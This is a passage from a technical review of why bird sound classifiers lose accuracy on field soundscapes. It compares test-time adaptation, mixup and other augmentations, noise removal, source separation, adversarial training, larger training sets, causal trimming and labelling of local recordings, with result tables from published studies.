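| AffectNet → RAF-DB | 72.16% | 74.83% | 70.50% | 74.28% |
| AffectNet → FERPlus | 58.79% | 60.12% | 58.48% | 66.33% |
| RAF-DB → AffectNet | 49.49% | 49.00% | 56.48% | 49.14% |
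| RAF-DB → FERPlus | 74.54% | 74.91% | 60.29% | 75.64% |
| FERPlus → AffectNet | 41.83% | 39.74% | 53.17% | 43.20% |
| FERPlus → RAF-DB | 80.96% | 80.38% | 67.05% | 79.79% |

SHOT's results range from a gain of 11.34 points to a loss of 14.25. TENT's changes are smaller, with three gains and three losses. As with the birds, the same method can help on one target and harm on another, but here the inputs are single-label photographs from only seven classes.

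Turnbull and colleagues attribute much of the pattern to label noise, and conclude that SHOT works best on noisy targets and TENT on clean ones. AffectNet is the noisiest dataset, with annotators agreeing on only 60.7% of a sample.

Class balance could explain SHOT's results equally well. AffectNet's standard validation set has equal numbers of each expression, whereas happy and neutral faces make up more than half of the other two collections. SHOT pushes a model towards predicting all classes equally often, so it should improve accuracy on AffectNet and reduce it on the others, which is what happened. SHOT also cut accuracy from 92.87% to 69.72% when the training and test photographs both came from RAF-DB, so there was no change of collection to correct. Turnbull and colleagues don't report the class proportions of their test data, so this explanation needs checking. A simple test would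 be to run SHOT on a balanced sample of RAF-DB.

### CLIP and the role of the network

The CLIP model classifies a photograph by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 20 methods of adapting CLIP. The paper tests them on natural shifts, including ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and two sets of new photographs, and on corruptions from ImageNet-C at the highest severity.

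| Method | What it adjusts | Natural shifts | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Nothing | 57.20% | 25.51% |
| TENT | Normalization layers | 57.55% | 26.94% |
| SAR | Normalization layers | 57.47% | 31.62% |
| DeYO | Normalization layers | 57.86% | 34.98% |
| TPS | Class representations | 63.01% | 27.43% |

The methods that adjust normalization layers gained up to 9.5 points on corruptions but less than one point on natural shifts. TPS, which adjusts the representation of each class, gained more on natural shifts than on corruptions. Huang and colleagues explain that noise and blur change simple image statistics, which normalization layers control. A method tested only on corruptions could therefore look much more widely useful than it is.

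The choice of network can matter as much as the shift. BATCLIP, another method that adjusts normalization layers, raised accuracy on corruptions from 25.51% to 30.91% with a transformer version of CLIP. With a ResNet-50 version, it lowered accuracy from 11.26% to 3.20% on corruptions and from 33.35% to 5.20% on ImageNet-Sketch. The ResNet-50 uses batch normalization, like the bird classifier, while the transformer normalizes each input separately. The two versions also differ in other ways, and batch normalization alone can't explain harmful adaptation, because Boudiaf and colleagues successfully adapted ResNets in their image experiments.

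Image classifiers can also collapse over time. TPT adapts CLIP's text prompt to each photograph and normally resets it before the next one. When Huang and colleagues removed the resets, accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 photographs and ended near 3%.

They also arranged photographs so that those of the same class arrived together, which often makes methods that use batch normalization fail. Most of the methods they tested on CLIP stayed close to the unadapted model's accuracy, but did worse as the grouping became stronger. When all the photographs of one class arrived before the next class began, a method called MOON reached 71.02% accuracy by using the grouping as evidence about the class. A bird that sings for several minutes creates a similar grouping, so consecutive clips could also help identify the species. But MOON assumes one class per image, and a recording of a dawn chorus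 contains several species at once.

### What the standard benchmarks are good for

Image benchmarks are a poor guide to which method will work best on birds. Across the eight methods, the rank correlation between accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and average mAP on birds is −0.33. For ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and VisDA-C, it is between 0.21 and 0.26. With only eight methods, none of these correlations is clearly different from zero. Much of the disagreement between the rankings comes from TENT, which ranks second or third on every image benchmark and last on birds.

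The image benchmarks still gave useful warnings when considered together. Someone who looked only at CIFAR-10-C would have chosen pseudo-labelling, but its collapse on ImageNet-Sketch would have shown that it was unsafe before any test on soundscapes. Although Boudiaf and colleagues developed NOTELA for bird sounds, it was among the better methods on all four image benchmarks and scored best on two. This suggests that some of what makes a method reliable carries over between images and sound.

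Corruption benchmarks also suit many real problems. For example, a factory camera with a dirty lens still photographs the same products in similar proportions, and every picture has the same blur. Recomputing the normalization statistics might work very well in this case, and CIFAR-10-C would be a reasonable benchmark for testing it.

The greatest advantage of the standard vision benchmarks is that researchers can change one factor at a time. In a soundscape, nobody can remove the wind while keeping the same birds, calls and distances. On ImageNet-C, a researcher can add each feature of the bird problem separately by keeping only ten of the 1,000 classes, combining several photographs into one input, or mixing several corruptions in the same test. Testing every combination of these three changes takes eight experiments, or forty if each is repeated at all five levels of severity. These experiments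 would show whether AdaBN fails only when a few classes dominate and the corruptions vary between images.

Boudiaf and colleagues set out to vary only the number of labels, so severity, imbalance, song type and modality remain confounded in their bird data. A matching set of experiments on sound could start with clean recordings of single birds and add noise, echoes and other species in known amounts. Comparing the two sets would test whether sound makes adaptation harder when other conditions are as similar as possible.

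## What training, preprocessing and a few local labels recover

Applying a remedy can also test whether a suspected cause matters. If removing steady noise raises accuracy by five points and changes nothing else, the noise was lowering accuracy by at least five points. A failed remedy is weaker evidence, because the remedy may be a poor one. Most remedies for bird classifiers change several things at once, so their gains show only roughly how much each cause contributes.

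### Mixing other birds into the training clips

For the BirdCLEF 2024 contest, teams trained classifiers on 24,459 Xeno-canto files of 182 species, and the organisers scored them on soundscapes from India's Western Ghats. *Addressing the Challenges of Domain Shift in Bird Call Classification* (Witting, de Heer and colleagues) describes one entry, whose models had a ROC-AUC above 0.99 on held-out focal recordings but about 0.70 at best on the soundscapes. Tuning that raised the focal score above about 0.98 lowered the soundscape score, so the focal score was a misleading measure of progress.

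To find out which augmentations helped, the team added them one at a time and trained five models at each step. These are the average contest scores, with the private and public parts weighted 65 to 35:

| Augmentation added | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.608 |
| Random phase shifts, to imitate noise | 0.606 |
| Random changes in the strength of each frequency | 0.606 |
| Replacing part of a clip with part of another | 0.614 |
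| Adding two clips together (mixup) | 0.643 |
| Replacing part of the spectrogram | 0.639 |

Only mixup clearly helped, adding 0.029. Retraining one configuration with different random seeds and data splits gave public scores from 0.629 to 0.685, so comparing just two models could not have shown this gain reliably. Focal scores were about 0.97, so the gap before mixup was about 0.36, and mixup closed roughly 8% of it. Witting and colleagues suggest that mixup helped because soundscapes often contain several birds at once. *Unmute the Patch Tokens* (2025), which trains on 64 examples per species, also calls mixup highly effective for bird sounds.

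Mixup changes more than the amount of overlap. The version in *Perch 2.0* combines clips x_i with random weights w_i:

mixed clip = Σ_i w_i x_i / √(Σ_i w_i²)

The division keeps the overall loudness about the same. If two equally loud birds get weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the second is 12 dB quieter than the first, as if it were singing from four times as far away. The label still marks both birds as fully present. Mixup can therefore counteract incomplete Xeno-canto labels, which train a classifier to ignore faint birds behind louder ones. In the first phase of Perch 2.0's training, an automatic search for good settings favoured two to five clips at roughly equal strength, which suggests that overlap mattered more than faintness.

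Developers can also mix in background sound, but some backgrounds contain useful clues. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) treats low-level noise and microphone gain as misleading, and habitat sounds as informative. Its method cuts out bird calls and pastes them onto other recordings from the same region. This varies the noise and gain while keeping, for example, Amazonian bird calls with the sounds of Amazonian insects.

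### Cleaning the recordings

Spectrograms of the Western Ghats soundscapes show steady horizontal stripes, probably from insects such as cicadas. Witting and colleagues estimated the background in each frequency band from the 25th percentile of its values, then subtracted it, which improved the contest score. A similar background subtraction reduced the losses in Frean and Marsland's New Zealand experiment.

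Making the test audio 100 times quieter helped even more, because it suppresses background noise in the spectrogram. The spectrogram takes log(x + ε), where x is the power and ε is a small constant, and then rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a quiet gap, some noise and a call have powers of 0.01, 1 and 100. With a negligible ε, they become 0, 0.5 and 1. Making the audio quieter is equivalent to raising ε, and with ε = 10 the noise drops to 0.04 while the call stays at 1. This helps only with calls that stand out from the noise, because a call as faint as the noise would fade too.

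The filter and the quieter audio both raised the score, but the filter reduced the measured distance between the features of the two kinds of recording from 41.4 to 37.6, while the quieter audio increased it to 46.7. The improvement therefore didn't depend on making the two kinds of recording more alike.

In clips with no birds, the models also assigned probabilities of 0.5 to 0.6 to a handful of species. The team trained a separate detector to find these clips and set all predictions for them to zero, but the score didn't improve. The detector had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of only 0.81, so it may have removed as many correct predictions as false ones. Empty clips could still be an important cause of error.

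The team also tried a simpler correction, which raised the score by about 0.02. They multiplied each prediction by that species' average probability over the whole four-minute soundscape. A probability of 0.3 becomes 0.06 if the species averages 0.2, but 0.006 if it averages 0.02. The average acts as a prior for each recording and favours birds that call repeatedly.

Better training may be able to improve performance on the soundscapes, because there is some evidence that they aren't simply harder than focal clips. Witting and colleagues found that the model had a ROC-AUC of 0.985 on 154 focal clips whose features resembled those of noisy soundscapes. But the model may have trained on some of those clips, and similar features don't guarantee equal difficulty.

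### Echoes

Reverberation has had less testing. A program can add echoes to a clean song x by convolving it with an impulse response h, which describes how a place responds to a sharp click:

y(t) = Σ_k h(k) x(t − k)

Each h(k) is the strength of the sound that arrives k samples late. Witting and colleagues suspected that echoes contributed to their loss but did not test this augmentation.

Hexeberg, Chitre and colleagues (2025), in *Localized time-frequency representation learning for bioacoustic classification in complex soundscapes*, used real echoes instead. Their recorders in the Singapore Botanic Gardens each had two microphones about 10 metres apart. They trained a network, without species labels, to produce similar features for two recordings of the same sound, using 18,811 such pairs. After further training with labels, the network performed 18.8% better, in relative terms, on recordings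 from outside Singapore than a network that skipped the first stage. The paired recordings differ in noise and distance as well as echoes, and they add training data, so the gain can't be attributed to reverberation alone.

### Separating the birds first

Sound separation handles overlapping sounds by splitting a recording into several channels, ideally with one bird in each. Clean recordings of every bird in a forest don't exist, so developers use mixture invariant training, in which they add two recordings together and train the separator to split the sum into channels that can be recombined into the original two recordings.

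In *Mixture-Constrained Max Pooling Improves Separation-Based Bird Species Classification*, Wang, Lahtinen and colleagues (2026) trained two separators this way on 28.9 hours of Xeno-canto clips from northern Europe. They ran an existing classifier on the original recording and all eight separated channels, then combined the results.

| Test data | Method | cmAP | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | No separation | 0.448 | 0.841 |
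| Finland | Separation, highest score per species | 0.477 | 0.882 |
| Finland | Separation with a limit on increases | 0.485 | 0.883 |
| Madagascar | No separation | 0.531 | 0.894 |
| Madagascar | Separation, highest score per species | 0.551 | 0.905 |
| Madagascar | Separation with a limit on increases | 0.553 | 0.908 |

With the limit, separation reduced ranking error, measured as one minus ROC-AUC, by about 26% in Finland and 13% in Madagascar. Overlap therefore plausibly causes a substantial part of the loss. But the separators also learned to remove added noise, and Wang and colleagues don't report results separately for clips with one bird. The Finnish clips also came from recordings chosen for having several species, so the gain would probably be smaller on ordinary soundscapes.

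Separation can also raise the scores of absent birds. In Finland, this happened in 80.5% of all species-clip pairs, though the average increase was only 0.013. Birds that were present gained 0.182 on average when their scores rose. The limit stops a separated channel from raising a probability to more than 51 times its original value, so a species at 0.001 can reach at most 0.051. The limit has no effect on species at 0.02 or above.

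Wang and colleagues report that 98.5% of the predictions the limit reduced in Finland belonged to absent bird species. Absent species made up 97% of the increases to begin with, so the limit was less selective than the 98.5% figure suggests. It reduced about 6% of the increases for absent species and 3% of those for species that were present.

### Training against the worst small changes

Random noise may miss the changes that confuse a classifier most. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues therefore searched for harmful ones in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*. For each spectrogram x, their method calculates which direction of change in each cell increases the loss, then moves every cell by a small amount ε in that direction:

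δ = ε · sign(∇_x L)

Training then minimizes

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · L(f(x + δ), f(x))

The first term rewards predicting the correct labels y, and the second rewards giving the altered spectrogram the same predictions as the original. λ balances the two. The method also makes small harmful changes to the network's weights during training. A second version chooses δ to change the network's features, rather than its loss, as much as possible.

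The team chose ε using labelled soundscapes from Powdermill. Of the five values they tried, 0.1 was the best for a ConvNeXt network, raising its cmAP there from 0.47 to 0.56. For AudioProtoPNet, which compares parts of a spectrogram with learned examples of each species, three values tied for the best result, from 0.49 to 0.59. They then used 0.1 everywhere. These are the cmAP scores on the seven test collections:

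| Site | ConvNeXt | AudioProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Peru | 0.25 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.32 |
| Colombia and Costa Rica | 0.34 → 0.39 | 0.36 → 0.40 |
| Hawai'i | 0.24 → 0.23 | 0.25 → 0.25 |
| High Sierras | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.46 → 0.50 |
| France and Spain | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.68 → 0.68 |
| Sapsucker Woods | 0.37 → 0.44 | 0.37 → 0.44 |
| Sierra Nevada | 0.31 → 0.34 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| Average | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.38 → 0.42 |

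The average gain is less than half the gain at Powdermill. Hawai'i gained nothing, perhaps because no change to a spectrogram can replace missing recordings of rare species. The version that targets features helped less, and lowered ConvNeXt's score in the High Sierras from 0.46 to 0.43.

These results suggest that sensitivity to small changes in the spectrogram accounts for part of the loss in performance. But the changes are artificial and don't imitate wind or distance, and altering the weights may have helped on its own. Training with random changes of the same size, with and without the altered weights, would show whether searching for harmful changes matters.

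### Larger and broader training

Perch 2.0 trained on 1.54 million recordings, including 896,255 from Xeno-canto and 571,698 from iNaturalist, another public archive. *Perch 2.0* lists no soundscape collections among its training data. The developers used labelled soundscapes from Powdermill and Caples to choose between models, but neither is among the test sites in this table:

| Classifier | Training recordings | cmAP | ROC-AUC | Top-1 accuracy |
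|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perch 1.0 | Mainly Xeno-canto | 0.356 | 0.839 | 0.613 |
| AudioProtoPNet | BirdSet's focal recordings | 0.423 | 0.896 | 0.623 |
| BirdMAE | BirdSet's focal recordings | 0.440 | 0.886 | 0.601 |
| Perch 2.0 | 1.54 million recordings | 0.431 | 0.908 | 0.665 |

The new Perch made 43% fewer ranking errors than the old one. The size of its training set probably doesn't fully explain this, because AudioProtoPNet achieved most of that improvement with BirdSet's largest training set, which has about a third as many recordings. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* confirms that AudioProtoPNet and BirdMAE both learned from that set. BirdMAE's score is slightly less independent, because its developers chose its settings using data from the High Sierras, one of the test sites.

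Perch 2.0 also has a larger network and new training tasks, including one in which a second classifier supplies labels for the first. Without those labels, its ROC-AUC was still 0.902. Training on random windows worked as well as training on the loudest ones. Some random windows don't contain the labelled bird, so these wrong labels seem to do the model little harm.

BirdNET is harder to compare because its training data included soundscapes, so a high score could be due to training on recordings from the test sites. A fair test needs recordings from sites that BirdNET's developers didn't use.

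Models that combine sound with language haven't removed the need for labels either. NatureLM-audio, which answers written questions about recordings, had a mean average precision of 0.153 on an animal-sound detection benchmark. Perch 2.0 reached about 0.50, but unlike NatureLM-audio, it had labelled examples for each task.

The variety of training data may matter more than the quantity. Napoli and White (2023), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for the Cross-Dataset Detection of Humpback Whale Calls*, trained a tiny network on about 100 minutes of audio from many sources. With training data from one source, the best of eight adaptation methods added 14 percentage points of accuracy. With six or more sources, adaptation no longer helped significantly. When the network trained on all but one of the nine groups of recordings, every adaptation method did worse than no adaptation in at least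 one group.

More sources usually meant more training data, so this experiment doesn't fully separate their effects. However, the tiny network also beat a detector trained on 187,000 hours from a single monitoring programme. Xeno-canto has thousands of contributors, but nearly all of their recordings are focal, so adding more recordings like these doesn't provide the variety that soundscapes would.

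### Removing unstable features

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming*, propose a method that adapts a classifier without training on its own predictions. It makes many altered versions of each test clip, for example by imitating different microphone gains. The species is the same in all of them, so the method finds the directions e_i in which the network's features z vary most and removes them:

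trimmed features = z − Σ_i (z · e_i) e_i

The method removes the same directions from every species' weights. Suppose a clip has features (3, 2), the wren's weights are (1, 2) and the sparrow's are (2, 1). The wren scores 7 and the sparrow 8, so the classifier predicts sparrow. If changing the gain affects only the first feature, removing that feature leaves scores of 4 and 2, and the prediction changes to wren.

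On 724 bird clips, the method raised the species-averaged F1 score from 22.74% to 31.14%, compared with 26.82% for SHOT and 23.16% for TENT. TENT may have been harmless here because the network was a transformer, which doesn't use batch normalization.

Liu and colleagues used the test labels to choose every method's settings. They tried up to 128 combinations for causal trimming, so some of its gain is probably luck, and a user without labels couldn't choose settings this way. The source classifier also seems to have been trained on soundscapes from the same regions as the test clips, which would make the shift smaller than one from focal recordings to soundscapes. These results therefore can't show whether trimming is better than NOTELA, whose settings were chosen on a separate site.

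### Labelling local recordings

Local labels can correct a classifier even when the cause of its errors is unknown. Hexeberg and colleagues tested BirdNET on 103 species in Singapore, restricting its output to those species. They then froze its network and trained new final layers on 3,259 labelled sounds, about 32 per species, which raised F1 from 0.619 to 0.877. Because the rest of the network stayed the same, its features must already have contained much of the information that the original output layer did not use.

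The test favoured the new layers because Hexeberg and colleagues divided the labelled sounds at random, so training and test sounds could come from the same recording session. Only 36.5% of the sounds came from soundscapes, and the rest were focal recordings from Xeno-canto. BirdNET may have trained on some of those focal recordings, which would raise its original score and make the gain look smaller.

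Some species need very few labels. Hexeberg and colleagues' own classifier learned the large-tailed nightjar from seven sounds in one 15-second recording, then found it in 66 of 112 recordings from outside Singapore. Of the 46 it missed, 17 contained a call type absent from its training data, so unfamiliar calls could explain over a third of the misses. Six other species with one to seven labelled sounds, however, had no correct detections.

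Choosing which clips to label also helps. In *Towards Deep Active Learning in Avian Bioacoustics*, Rauch, Huseljic and colleagues (2024) started with ten labelled clips from the High Sierras and added ten at a time up to 510, or about 43 minutes of audio. They retrained the last layer of Perch after each round. Labelling the clips with the highest entropy gave results up to 15% better than labelling random ones. Choosing a varied set of clips was also effective early on. High entropy is useful here because an expert resolves the uncertainty by labelling the clip, whereas TENT only makes the model more confident.

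The published High Sierras results are improvements over random selection, so they don't show how accuracy itself rose with the number of labels.

With good features, a few labels can be enough to train a useful classifier, even for animals that were rare in the pretraining data. In *Perch 2.0 transfers 'whale' to underwater tasks*, Burns, Harrell and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on Perch 2.0's features using a few labelled examples of marine sounds. Perch's training data included almost no marine mammals, but its features generally worked better than those of the other models tested, including one built for whales.

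Labelling may take about as much work as unsupervised adaptation. In one of the earlier examples, checking an adapted model for a five-point drop in accuracy took 489 clips, nearly as many as the High Sierras experiment used for training, although an expert would have to listen to only some of the 489. A group that can do this much labelling could use some of the labelled clips to retrain the last layer and keep the rest, from different recording days, to check that the new classifier is better.
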